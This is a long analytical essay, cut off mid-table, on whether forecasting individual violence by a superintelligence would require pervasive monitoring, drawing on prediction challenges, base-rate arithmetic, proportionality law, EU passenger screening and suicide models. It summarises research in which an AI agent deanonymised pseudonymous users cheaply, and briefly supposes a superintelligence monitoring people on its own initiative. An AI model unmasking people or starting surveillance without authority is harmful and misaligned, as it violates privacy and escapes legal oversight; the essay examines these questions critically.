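# Pervasive Monitoring as the Price of Forecasting Individual Harm

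## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Pervasive monitoring is the continuous collection or examination of data on the behaviour of everyone in a population, whether or not anyone suspects them. One reason to want it is to stop people before they harm others. Police and courts already make forecasts for that purpose. According to *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (2026), law enforcement agencies compile data from sources such as vehicle registration forms and social media posts, often without any mechanism for oversight. Judges consult scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and Solove (2026), on the TeachPrivacy blog, notes that these scores affect sentence length.

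The courtroom scores cover only people who have already come before a judge. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including prediction, might forecast much better. But nobody knows beforehand who the few future attackers are, so a system meant to find them would have to look at everyone.

1. Preventing a harm before a person acts requires an individual harm forecast: a probability that a named person will commit a given harmful act within a given time.
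2. Accurate individual harm forecasts require detailed data on everyone.
3. Collecting that data intrudes on everyone's autonomy, that is, on each person's capacity to form their own aims and act on them.
4. So the intrusion may outweigh the harm that the forecasts prevent.

The word "may" is important here. The three premises establish that prevention has a drawback, but not how serious the drawback is or how much harm the forecasts would prevent. Someone could accept all three and still think prevention is well worth it.

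The argument can also fail at premise 1. A locked cockpit door stops hijackers without anyone forecasting who they are, and if similar measures prevent enough harm, premise 1 is false, or at least much less important. Premise 2 may be wrong because a forecaster might manage with less than complete data, or because even complete data might leave too much to chance, in which case the monitoring would achieve little. Premise 3 depends on what surveillance does to people, and on whether monitoring by a machine would intrude at all if the machine never disclosed what it recorded or made mistakes. The conclusion then requires an estimate of the harm prevented, which is smaller than the harm foreseen, and a way to weigh it against the intrusion.

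### Forecasting an act and detecting one

Detection means noticing a harmful act, or a step towards it, that has already begun. If a man writes out a plan to attack his former workplace and buys a weapon the next day, a system that picks this up has detected something. Suppose instead that he has done nothing of the kind, but his debts, sleep and messages resemble those of past attackers. A system that gives him a 3% chance of assaulting somebody within the year has made a forecast. The two overlap, since a plan is both a step already taken and evidence of what comes next. Detection can also require as much monitoring as forecasting, because a system has to read every message to find every written threat. But the man can dispute or explain a detected step, while a forecast gives him nothing comparable to dispute.

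Fiction has blurred the difference between predicting an act and foreseeing it. In Philip K. Dick's story "The Minority Report" (1956) and the 2002 film of it, police arrest people for murders that psychics have foreseen. Solove points out that the film's psychics have a vision of the act itself, whereas an algorithm predicts from past data, largely about what other people did. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant challenged his sentence, arguing that a risk score built from other people's reoffending had denied him an individualised judgement. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge because the trial judge kept the final discretion. A superintelligence could know far more about the defendant than the score took into account, but it would still be inferring a future act from past regularities.

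### Building a forecaster and applying it

Premise 2 treats two demands for data as one. Mühlhoff (2023), in *Predictive privacy*, explains that a predictive model uses easily obtained facts about a person to estimate something that is hard to obtain. To build one, a developer needs a group of people for whom both are on record. In Mühlhoff's example, even if only a small percentage of Facebook's more than two billion users state their sexual orientation, a developer can train a model on those several million people and use it to estimate the orientation of all the other users, including those who deliberately kept it private.

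For violence, the equivalent training data would be records of the earlier behaviour of past offenders and non-offenders. The group would have to be large, because serious violence is rare, but it need not include everyone. To forecast what Alice will do, however, the system needs reasonably recent data about her. Since nobody knows in advance who will turn violent, it needs the same data about everyone else. The pressure towards pervasive monitoring therefore comes mainly from applying the model.

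This limits what the usual technical protections can do. Engineers can anonymise the training data, usually at some loss of accuracy. *You Still See Me* (2024) points out that such techniques protect the people whose records trained the model, but other people may later be harmed by its use. In some cases a privacy-preserving model even learns better, and what it has learned about people like Alice helps it single her out.

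Moving from the estimate to a decision is a further step, which Mühlhoff calls the prediction gap. Smoking and cancer are correlated across a population, but treating Alice as a future cancer patient because she smokes is a bet on a single case. A flag, meaning a forecast high enough to trigger a closer look or an intervention, is the same kind of bet.

### One thousand people

Four numbers measure how good the predictions are. Suppose, using figures invented to keep the arithmetic easy, that 10 out of 1,000 people will commit a serious assault in the next year if nobody intervenes. The system examines data on all 1,000 and flags 107 of them.

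| | Would commit the assault | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of the population that will commit the act in the period, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. *Sensitivity* is the share of future offenders whom the system flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Among people who would not offend, the *false positive rate* is the share whom the system flags, here 99 out of 990, or 10%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who would have offended, here 8 out of 107, or about 7.5%. It can be calculated from the other three numbers with a short formula.

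The last two are easy to confuse. In this example more than nine in ten flags are wrong, even though a false positive rate of 10% sounds as though nine in ten are right. "Accuracy" in the everyday sense is also misleading, because the system classifies 899 of the 1,000 people correctly (89.9%), while a system that flagged nobody would classify 990 correctly.

Such a table is hard to fill in for a working system. Matsumi and Solove (2025), in *The Prediction Society*, argue that acting on a forecast can make it impossible to find out whether it would have come true. Suppose officers visit all 107 flagged people and no assault follows. Nobody can then distinguish the 8 people whom the visits stopped from the 99 who were never going to hurt anyone. To tell them apart, somebody would have to leave some flagged people alone and wait, which is ethically troubling when the forecast act is a killing.

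### Three ways to lose autonomy

The most visible loss is direct interference, which happens when someone questions, restrains or detains a person, or takes an option away from them. In the example it falls on the 107. How bad it is depends on whether a flag leads to, say, a conversation with a social worker or a month in a cell.

A second loss is the chilling effect, in which people give up lawful acts because they know or suspect they are being watched. It can affect people who are never flagged. *Fighting Pre-Crime?* says that people who have broken no law may come to think twice about what they do and even what they say. This is plausible, but how far it happens would have to be measured.

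Domination, which is harder to see, means being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. A woman might live under the system for decades without being flagged or changing her plans because of it. She has suffered neither of the other losses, yet whoever controls the system could have decided to stop her at any time. Keeping the monitoring secret would prevent the chilling effect but probably make the domination worse, because people can't contest a power they don't know about. Matsumi and Solove make a similar point when they write that people become less able to decide their own future as the organisations that run predictive systems gain power to shape it.

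In *Living with artificial intelligence*, the Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold (2018) describe the trade-off between safety and autonomy in its most general form. Humans treat one another badly, so a powerful AI that copied human conduct would be dangerous. They argue that, to be safe, such machines should be ethically as well as cognitively superhuman. This raises a "getting-started" problem, which is how to specify the right goals when people are confused about them and disagree. It also raises a "destination" problem, which would remain even if the machines turned out as hoped. Machines with higher ethical standards than ours could be expected to discourage lapses that we now take for granted, and by relying on them we might lose some of our autonomy without noticing. Price and Vold ask whether people want to live in such a "well-curated moral zoo".

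Price and Vold accept that some freedoms are not worth mourning, such as the freedom to keep slaves or to send children to work in factories. A system that only stopped people from harming others would likewise remove a freedom that nobody was entitled to, so the 10 future attackers would have no grounds to complain about losing the chance to attack. Any serious complaint has to be about what happens to the 990, or about what the system does to the 10 besides stopping them. Price and Vold's essay is short and mostly asks questions, so they name the trade-off without offering a way to measure either side.

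### What each side can say

Supporters of monitoring can also appeal to autonomy. A murder victim loses all of it, permanently, and victims who survive can suffer each of the three losses just described. An assault is direct interference. People who fear violence stay indoors and turn down night shifts, which is a chilling effect caused by crime. Someone who lives with a violent partner is subject to that partner's power to interfere at will, even on days when nothing happens. An objection to monitoring based on autonomy therefore has to count the autonomy people lose to violence as well as what they lose to monitoring.

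The law seems to lean the same way on at least one point. In his lecture *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality*, Lord Reed (2026), President of the UK Supreme Court, explains that the European Convention on Human Rights states the right to life in absolute terms but qualifies the right to respect for private life, so a state may interfere with privacy on certain conditions. A supporter of monitoring therefore need not treat privacy as untouchable, though this difference can't settle the matter alone, since almost any safety measure might save a life.

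The case against pervasive monitoring starts with who bears the loss. In the example, the system examines 1,000 people every day to find 10, and the other 990 have done nothing to invite the scrutiny. A small loss for each person may add up to a large one over a whole population and a lifetime.

The fairness of the burden that monitoring imposes matters as well as its size. People sometimes object that statistical forecasts violate a right to be treated as an individual. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, interprets this as a right to a fair distribution of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. She argues that this right allows statistical prediction if citizens can anticipate which variables will count against them and act to avoid them. A superintelligence that drew on thousands of faint signals would have trouble meeting that condition, because no ordinary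 person could work out what to avoid.

Supporters reasonably reply that although the attackers are few, hardly anyone knows in advance who the victims will be, so the protection is spread across the population just as the monitoring is. Each person gives up something and gets a somewhat lower chance of a terrible loss. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much the chance falls and how much each person gives up.

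### The order in which courts ask

Courts meet the same kind of problem when a government restricts a right for the public good. Their test is proportionality. Reed traces the idea to Aristotle and finds it in Magna Carta, under which a free man's fine had to match the degree of his offence; German administrative law later made it a structured standard, and the European courts adopted it. The leading British authority dates from 2013 and concerned an Iranian bank that the government had shut out of London's financial markets in order to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. Following a Canadian model, Reed divided the analysis into four parts:

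1. Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the objective?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have served, without unacceptably compromising the objective?
4. Does the severity of the effects on people's rights outweigh the importance of the objective, to the extent that the measure will contribute to it?

The UK Supreme Court restated these stages in a 2025 sanctions case. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applies a closely related test to covert surveillance, asking whether a measure has a legitimate purpose and is suitable, necessary and "proportionate in the strict sense".

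Preventing murder and serious assault is plainly important enough, which leaves three questions: does the system work, is it necessary, and is it worth the damage it does? A system that can't forecast fails the first of these, so there is no need to decide how much privacy is worth. Reed cites Beverley McLachlin, a Canadian chief justice, for the point that the earlier parts of the test all concern the measure's purpose, and only the fourth, the final balancing, takes full account of the damage. A system that caught every future murderer and had no less intrusive alternative could therefore still fail the fourth part. Under the closing words of that part, a measure's objective counts in its favour only to the extent that the measure will actually achieve it.

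A measure does not fail just because it covers everyone. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that a general rule can be proportionate even if it leads to harsh results in individual cases. But judges consider proportionality only once a measure has a basis in law, and they give weight to how carefully a parliament considered it. A superintelligence that began monitoring people on its own initiative would have neither a legal basis nor parliamentary scrutiny, so a court would stop it before considering proportionality.

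## Finding out what would have to be watched

Premise 2 was that accurately forecasting individual harm requires detailed data on everyone. One way to test this is to give skilled researchers such data and see how accurate their forecasts get. For violence, the data would be hard to assemble and harder to share, but a group in the Netherlands has run a similar experiment with births.

### A whole country's records

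*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands (PreFer), a data challenge in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Many teams worked on this same problem, using only information from 2020 or earlier. The organisers scored the teams on people whose outcomes had been withheld from them.

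The data came from two sources. The first was the Dutch population registers, which hold tax, employment, education, benefit and housing records for everyone in the country, as well as who is related to or lives near whom. Most of these records go back to the mid-1990s, and they covered about 5.9 million people in the age group. The organisers withheld records of medical treatments and prescriptions because they considered them too sensitive. The second source was a long-running survey that asked about health, personality, values, the quality of people's relationships and whether they wanted children. It had known outcomes for only 1,382 people.

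The organisers scored each model with a measure called F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (machine-learning papers call these recall and precision):

F1 = 2 × (sensitivity × positive predictive value) / (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and a low value for either of its two components pulls it down, so a model can't score well by flagging nearly everyone or hardly anyone. The invented assault system in the previous section would score only about 0.14 because most of its flags were wrong, and a system that flagged nobody would score 0.

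| Model | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers, best model | 64% | 55% | 0.59 |
| Registers, a few basic demographic facts | 12% | 49% | 0.19 |
| Survey, best model | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |
| Survey, stated intentions only | 55% | 76% | 0.64 |
| Survey, a few basic demographic facts | 18% | 39% | 0.25 |

In the registers, 15% of people had a child in the period, or about 150 of every 1,000 residents. The best register model would have picked out 96 of those 150, missed 54, and wrongly picked out nearly 80 others. That is far better than guessing, and its F1 score is three times that of the demographic model. But even with a quarter of a century of official records, the model is still far from predicting reliably what a particular person will do.

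The small survey seems to have predicted births better than the registers did, but part of its advantage came from its sample. Births were more common among the survey respondents whose outcomes were known (22%), and F1 rises when the outcome is more common. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, only slightly above the register model's 0.59. When they compared the two models on the same group of people, the register model still made larger errors. The safest reading is that the records of an entire country predicted births no better than a questionnaire answered by about a thousand people.

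Sivak and colleagues retrained the best register model on samples of different sizes and found that adding people beyond about 100,000 brought only marginal gains, though some 4 million were available for training. More sophisticated methods did not help either. One team trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on life histories written as sequences of events. Another turned the records into ordinary prose and fine-tuned a large language model on them. Both scored 0.57, just below a standard method based on decision trees. Averaging the best models together brought no improvement. The top five models all missed the same 21% of the people who went on to have a child.

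This both weakens and supports premise 2. A sample of 100,000 people would be nearly as good as a whole nation for building a forecaster of births, but that sample contains some 15,000 births. If a model needs a certain number of positive examples, which is only a rough guess, the equivalent sample for an act committed by one person in a thousand would be 15 million people. The rarer the act, the closer the builder comes to needing data on everyone just to build the forecaster. Applying it requires everyone's data in any case.

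### Two questions about intentions

The fourth row of the table is the most useful result here. It comes from a model with a single variable, which the researchers built from two survey questions: whether respondents expected to have more children, and within how many years they hoped to have the next one. That model scored 0.64. Only 38% of the submitted models beat it, and the best, which used 86 variables chosen using demographic theory, scored 0.76.

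Sivak and colleagues also ran the reverse test, removing every question about intentions from the best model and retraining it. Its score dropped from 0.76 to 0.65. A second model, in which the algorithm chose from all the available variables, fell from 0.71 to 0.54. All the other information in the best model, combined, therefore predicted about as well as the answers to two questions. With a test group of 395 people these scores are imprecise, and I would not read much into a difference of 0.01, but the overall pattern is clear.

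Some of the predictive power of the intentions variable comes from detection, in the sense used earlier, rather than forecasting. One of its nine categories is for people who said that they or their partner were already pregnant, so the process had already begun. The register model shows a similar pattern. Its sensitivity was highest for births in the first months of 2021, because many of those mothers would already have been pregnant when the data ended, and it fell for later births.

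Intentions don't fully predict who will have a child either. People who hoped for a child within three years had one less often than people who hoped for one within a year or two, perhaps because they put off trying, changed their minds or didn't find the partner they expected to. Of 337 partnered women who said they expected no more children, 12 had one anyway.

If violence is anything like this, the most useful data is what people privately intend, which tax files don't record. The Dutch respondents shared their intentions freely because they had no reason to hide them. A man who means to kill his former wife will not say so on a questionnaire, so a forecasting system would have to look where he might reveal it, such as in his messages, searches or conversations with a chatbot, and it would have to do the same for everyone else. This supports a more uncomfortable version of premise 2, because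 the monitoring would have to reach the things people most want to keep to themselves.

### How much is left to chance

The best models were far from perfect. More monitoring could help if they lacked information, but not if the remaining errors were due to chance. The *predictive ceiling* is the best accuracy possible with given information, when the rest of the outcome is chance. Births are one of the few outcomes for which anyone can estimate this ceiling, because reproductive medicine has measured some of the chances involved.

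Sivak and colleagues did this by simulation:

1. They created an artificial population in which only age, having a partner and wanting a child affected whether someone had one.
2. Everyone with a partner who wanted a child tried to conceive every month. The simulation gave each of them a randomly drawn level of fertility and then rolled the dice, month by month, on conception and on whether the pregnancy ended in a birth.
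3. A small number of those who did not want a child had one through contraceptive failure, again at random.
4. The researchers then trained a model on this population and gave it all three of the facts that mattered. Any mistakes it still made had to come from the dice.

On the survey data, this all-knowing model scored 0.94 if 1% of births result from contraceptive failure, and 0.86 if the figure is 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned. On the register data, it scored between 0.88 and 0.96. The best real survey model scored 0.76, which is 0.24 below a perfect score, so chance contraceptive failures account for between a quarter and a little over half of the gap. Missing data, imperfect methods and other kinds of chance must explain the rest.

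The estimated ceiling could be too low, because some of what the simulation treats as luck may depend on genes or exposure to pollution, which someone could in principle measure. It could also be too high, because the simulation leaves out luck in health, work and love, and assumes that nobody changes their mind for three years. Sivak and colleagues think that on balance it is probably too high.

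Supporters of monitoring might argue that a superintelligence could raise the ceiling on predictive accuracy. Perhaps it could, but it would have to collect more information, because the ceiling always depends on what the forecaster knows. To predict conception better than the simulation allows, a forecaster would need to know what is happening in a particular woman's body in a particular month. The information left to collect tends to be more intimate than what the forecaster already has.

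### Why births are an imperfect guide to violence

Serious violence is much rarer than births, and rare acts are harder to forecast, as the next section explains. Births are also better recorded. The Dutch registers list practically every child and its legal parents, so the models were trained on accurate records. The police never learn of many assaults, so a model trained on arrests or convictions learns to predict who gets caught rather than who commits assault.

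Concealment is another difficulty, and it has no counterpart in the Dutch data. Much violence also involves no plan that anyone could discover beforehand. Two strangers who fight outside a bar at two in the morning may have had no intention of hurting anyone at midnight. Whether a fight happens depends on who else is there and what they say, which neither man's records contain.

Some of the differences favour the forecaster. The Dutch teams had no medical records, messages or location data, and a superintelligence with all of these might do much better. Certain kinds of violence also build up over a long time. Violence by a partner who has been violent before may well be easier to predict than a couple's decision about a third child. PreFer therefore doesn't establish how predictable violence is, but it does show that a very large quantity of records on everyone, even with capable people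 working on them, doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts about individuals.

### Hundreds of other outcomes

The earlier Fragile Families Challenge suggested that births are not unusually hard to predict. In that contest, whose results were published in 2020, hundreds of researchers used survey data on American children and their families to predict six outcomes at age 15. None of the entries was very accurate, and the best only modestly outperformed a linear model with four variables that a specialist had chosen.

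*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes instead of six. The survey follows children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, and deliberately includes many born to unmarried mothers. Interviewers spoke to parents, teachers and carers, and later to the children themselves. After cleaning the data, the researchers had more than 15,000 variables from birth to age nine, and used them to try to predict what the families would report when the children were fifteen. For each outcome they trained up to 15,160 models, chose the one that did best on one part of the data, and scored it on another.

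They scored the models with R², which compares a model's errors with those of someone who guesses the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model was no better than the guess. The median score across the 484 outcomes was 0.03, and 31% of them scored zero or below.

Cantrell and colleagues then measured how much the full procedure improved on a regression with one variable, whichever had the strongest linear association with the outcome. The median gain was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median score was 0.35, the median gain was only 0.06. The gain was larger for the child's height, where the full procedure scored 0.62 and the benchmark, which used the child's sex, scored 0.33. But the simple model scored about as well as the full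 procedure once the researchers added the child's height at age nine.

What the models predicted well was mostly what changes slowly, such as height, weight, household income and whether the parents were married. Several of the other outcomes concern aggression or trouble at school, which is as close as the study comes to the subject of this report:

| Outcome at age 15 | Reported by | R², full procedure | R², one variable |
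|---|---|---|---|
| Ever suspended or expelled | Caregiver | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Is cruel, bullies or is mean to others | Caregiver | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Threatens people | Caregiver | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Has been in a serious physical fight | Young person | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Scale of delinquent behaviour | Young person | 0.05 | 0.00 |

These numbers are very low, but a model with a low R² can still be useful. Suppose 10% of teenagers get into serious fights, and a model divides them into two equal groups, one with a 15% risk and the other with a 5% risk. Its R² would be just under 0.03, even though every probability it gives is correct and one group is three times as likely to fight as the other. A school or youth club could therefore use a model that scores 0.06 to decide where to send help, but not to identify which teenagers will fight, since even in the riskier group in this example 85% never will.

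The study has limits. Six years is a long time in a child's life, and a forecaster with last week's data would surely do better than one with data from primary school. The sample was only 2,121 families because the researchers are saving the other half for a final check after peer review. They used standard methods and have not yet tried the newest ones. The sociologist Matthew Salganik is also an author of all three studies, so they are not fully independent, though the teams that competed in the two contests had every incentive to show that accurate prediction was possible.

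### Whether greater intelligence needs less data

A superintelligence might get more out of the same records than the competitors did, just as a good doctor sees more in an X-ray than a layman does. If so, it might need to watch people less.

PreFer gives some reason for doubt, since very different methods scored nearly the same and failed on many of the same people. One would expect this if the methods lacked information, which no amount of reasoning can supply. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the methods were all roughly equally capable and could have missed the same patterns in the data.

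The results are different for ordinary text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the link and other direct identifiers, had a model summarise what each person had written, and gave the summary to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67%), and 90% of the names it proposed were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

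A second experiment comes closer to isolating what the intelligence contributes. Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles from a fixed pool, with a threshold that kept 99% of the proposed matches correct. An older matching technique found 0.1% of the matches. A language model that extracted the relevant facts from each profile and then searched for similar ones found 4.4%. When a model also reasoned about the leading candidates, the share rose to 45.1%. The text was the same throughout, and nearly all of the improvement came from interpreting it better.

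The researchers acknowledge that most pseudonymous people are harder to find than these, who linked to their LinkedIn pages and so were not trying very hard to hide. On the harder task of matching accounts across Reddit's film communities, the system found only 2.8% at the same threshold. The models may not have found anything that a skilled investigator would have missed, but they made the search cheaper. At $1 to $4 per account, going through ten million accounts would cost $10 million to $40 million. A government could easily afford that, but it could not assign a detective to each of ten million people.

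Models can infer more than names. *Beyond PII* (2025) summarises research in which language models estimated people's location, age, income and sex from their writing, and notes that similar inferences now work on images. The models don't have to be large. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) converted Reddit comments into numbers and trained very simple classifiers on them. The classifiers could often predict an author's gender, country of origin or personality type better than a naive guess, though their accuracy varied by topic.

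Inferences of this kind can also be confidently wrong. In the case study *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading language models misjudged an author's age. Their confidence did not match their accuracy, and explaining their answers did not correct the mistake. The paper also describes a test by Berman and colleagues in which eleven models had to attribute quotations using indirect evidence, and their accuracy differed widely by race and gender. A monitoring system that relied on such inferences would probably be wrong more often about some groups than others.

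Whether greater intelligence can replace more data seems to depend on whether the existing data already contain the answer. The Hacker News user's scattered remarks about his job and city pointed to his name. A superintelligence would presumably also be very good at finding a plan that somebody has half revealed in forty messages. But if a man has made no plan, his messages don't contain the answer to whether he will hit someone next March. Greater intelligence should therefore help a great deal with detection and with working out what people intend, but much less with forecasts about people who have formed no intention yet.

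A capable system needs fewer new sensors, but it makes the traces people already leave more revealing. Those traces are so rich that, according to research cited by Lermen and colleagues, four points in place and time single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. A government might not have to install a single camera. Suppose somebody complained about a landlord under a made-up name in 2015. The complaint disclosed very little then, because nobody was going to spend a day working out who wrote it, but it now discloses a good deal, and the writer can't take it back.

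The number of devices would therefore be a poor measure of the intrusion, because a superintelligence could collect no new data and still know far more about everyone than any police force ever has.

### Why opting out may not help

Letting people refuse monitoring may protect them less than they expect, because their contacts' posts can also be used to predict what they will write. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2019), Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell studied the posts of thousands of Twitter users and of the contacts they interacted with most. They used information theory to estimate an upper limit on how well any method could predict a user's next words from earlier text. The contacts' posts alone contained about 95% of the predictive accuracy potentially available, and eight or nine contacts were enough to match what the user's own posts would provide.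 In principle, someone who had never joined the platform could be profiled through friends who use it.

This result is about words, and it describes a limit on what is possible, not a working system. People who talk to each other discuss the same football match and use the same slang, so an observer can learn what interests them but not much about what any one of them will do. The Dutch registers also included people's relatives and neighbours, so the teams could use facts such as whether somebody's sister had just had a baby, but the best score was still 0.59. An observer can probably learn a person's general profile from their friends, but can learn an intention that way only if the person has told the friends or let it show.

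For supporters of monitoring, a right to opt out protects the wrong people. An ordinary person who opts out on principle is still fairly easy to profile, while someone who is planning an attack and keeps quiet about it gains real protection. The system would therefore miss some of the people it was built to find, and whoever ran it would be under constant pressure to abolish the right.

### The UK homicide prediction project

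The UK Ministry of Justice has already tried to forecast killings, on a much smaller scale. In April 2025 Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, published documents about the project that it had obtained under freedom of information law. Officials first called it the "homicide prediction project" and later renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment". The project used police and government data, including records from Greater Manchester Police on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, to look for characteristics that raise the risk of committing homicide.

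According to Statewatch, the data went well beyond criminal records. It included the age at which a person first appeared as a victim, including of domestic violence, and markers for mental health, addiction, self-harm, suicide, vulnerability and disability. The documents described these health markers as likely to have significant predictive power. The Dutch organisers had excluded health records from their competition as too sensitive, but the British officials thought the same kind of data was worth including because it might predict well. Anyone under pressure to prevent murders would be tempted to reason the same way.

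The ministry replied that the project was for research only. It said the work used existing data on convicted offenders to better understand the risk that people on probation would commit serious violence. It also said it would publish a report in due course. Statewatch maintained that the data also covered people with no conviction, including victims and people who had asked the police for help. Officials denied this.

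The disagreement matters for premise 2 because, if the ministry is right, the project examined only people who had already been convicted. Like the courtroom risk scores, it could never flag someone whose first offence is a killing. The most important figure in any published result is how much the health markers improve a forecast based on age, sex and criminal record alone. The American survey suggests the gain may be small, in which case the ministry would have examined the mental health records of a great many people for little improvement in its forecasts.

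## Working out how accurate the forecasts must be and can be

The Ministry of Justice was looking for facts about people that raise the risk of homicide. A fact can raise that risk a great deal and still be a poor guide to who will kill, because so few people ever do. The formula for the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, shows how poor:

Positive predictive value = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

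Here b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. The top of the fraction is the share of the population that the system flags correctly, and the bottom adds the share that it flags by mistake.

### Five killers in 100,000 people

Suppose that 5 in every 100,000 people will kill somebody within the next year if nobody stops them. Suppose also, generously, that a superintelligence flags 99% of these people and only 0.1% of everybody else.

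1. Of the 5 future killers, the system flags 4.95, or about 5.
2. Of the 99,995 other people, it flags about 100.
3. So 4.95 of its 104.95 flags are right, which is 4.7%.

In a country with 60 million adults, the system would flag about 2,970 of the 3,000 future killers, but also some 60,000 people who would not have killed anyone. More than 95% of the people flagged would therefore be false positives.

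Catching the last 1% of killers would barely help, since perfect sensitivity only raises the share of correct flags to 4.8%. Nearly everything depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Wrong flags per 100,000 people | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 4.7% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 33% |
| 0.005% | 5 | 50% |
| 0.00005% | 0.05 | 99% |

The system can wrongly flag only one in 20,000 innocent people for half its flags to be right, and only one in two million for 99% to be.

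The *positive likelihood ratio* is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Multiplying the odds that someone will kill by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. The odds for an average person are about 1 to 20,000, so the ratio has to be about 20,000 for a flagged person to be as likely as not to kill, and the imagined system has a ratio of 990.

A flag from such a system would still be informative. The people it flags are about 940 times as likely to kill as the average person, and a police force would want such a list. But the error rate is for a single year. If the mistakes fell on different people at random each year, the system would flag about 6% of peaceful people at some point in 60 years of adult life. If it kept making the same mistakes about the same people, it would flag fewer of them, but some would spend their whole lives under suspicion.

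Checking everyone twice can reduce false flags, and it helps most when the second check uses a fact that the first one lacked. If a second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, it would clear all but 0.1 of the 100 innocent people and keep 4.9 of the killers, so 98% of the remaining flags would be right. But a second forecaster that reads the same messages and bank records will tend to make the same mistakes.

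### Air passengers

The European Union already screens a whole population in two stages. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send the booking records of everyone who flies into or out of the EU to a national passenger information unit. Computers compare these passenger name records (PNR) with law enforcement databases and fixed criteria. The European Commission (2020) gives examples of such criteria, including booking through a travel agency that traffickers are known to use, or taking a longer and more expensive route than a tourist or business traveller would choose. An official then reviews every match by hand.

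A Belgian human rights association challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court noted from the Commission's figures that in 2018 and 2019, individual review found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated stage were wrong matches. The positive predictive value of that stage was therefore at most about 17%.

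Even this figure makes the system look better at forecasting than it is. A match counts as "right" if an official confirmed it, whether or not the passenger had committed or would commit a crime. The figure also combines matches against the criteria with matches against databases, and checking whether a passenger is on a wanted list is much easier than forecasting a murder. It also leaves out offenders who flew without triggering any match.

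The court called the scheme a "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance regime and a serious interference with privacy, but allowed it to continue. It reasoned that the errors make the system less suitable but not unsuitable, because the screening had already identified some passengers who posed a risk, and that its suitability depends essentially on the human check. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* that being wrong about five people in six should itself be ample evidence that the analysis is unsuitable. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the court never said how many false positives would be too many.

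What it did instead was to restrict how the system may be used:

- No authority may take a decision that significantly affects a passenger on the strength of the automated processing alone.
- The units may compare the records only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have under alert.
- The criteria must take account of exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances, and must not discriminate even indirectly.
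- The system may serve only to combat terrorism and serious crime that has some objective link with air travel. Ordinary crime does not justify it.

According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the units may keep everyone's records for six months, but after that they may keep only the records of passengers about whom there is objective evidence of a risk. A member state may extend the screening to all flights within the EU only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat.

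The criteria must also be fixed in advance, and the Court of Justice held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Such a system might be too opaque for anyone to understand why it had matched a given passenger. The official could not then review the match properly, and the passenger could not challenge it in court. The ruling interprets one directive about air travel, so it doesn't ban machine learning from policing in general. But its reasoning would apply to almost any forecaster that found its own patterns in people's lives, including a superintelligence, unless it could explain each flag in terms that a judge could check.

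Human review also works better at an airport than it would for forecasts of murder. An official who suspects a wrong match can compare a date of birth or a passport number. Someone reviewing a forecast that Alice will kill her brother would have no equivalent fact to look up, and would mostly reread the data that produced the forecast.

### Suicide

Suicide prediction is a closer comparison because suicide is rare and grave, hospitals hold detailed records, and researchers have spent a decade applying machine learning to those records. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm.

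In the studies that followed a group of patients over time, the models for suicide had a pooled sensitivity of 45% and a false positive rate of 5%, so they missed more than half of the people who died by suicide. The likelihood ratio was 9.9. When 0.7% of patients died by suicide in a year, about 6% of flags were correct. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are no better than the older paper risk scales and are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment.

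They also calculated how a model would perform in groups with different base rates, using a likelihood ratio of 10, roughly what the studies achieved, and a ratio of 50, which is far better:

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Flags right at a ratio of 10 | Flags right at a ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20% |
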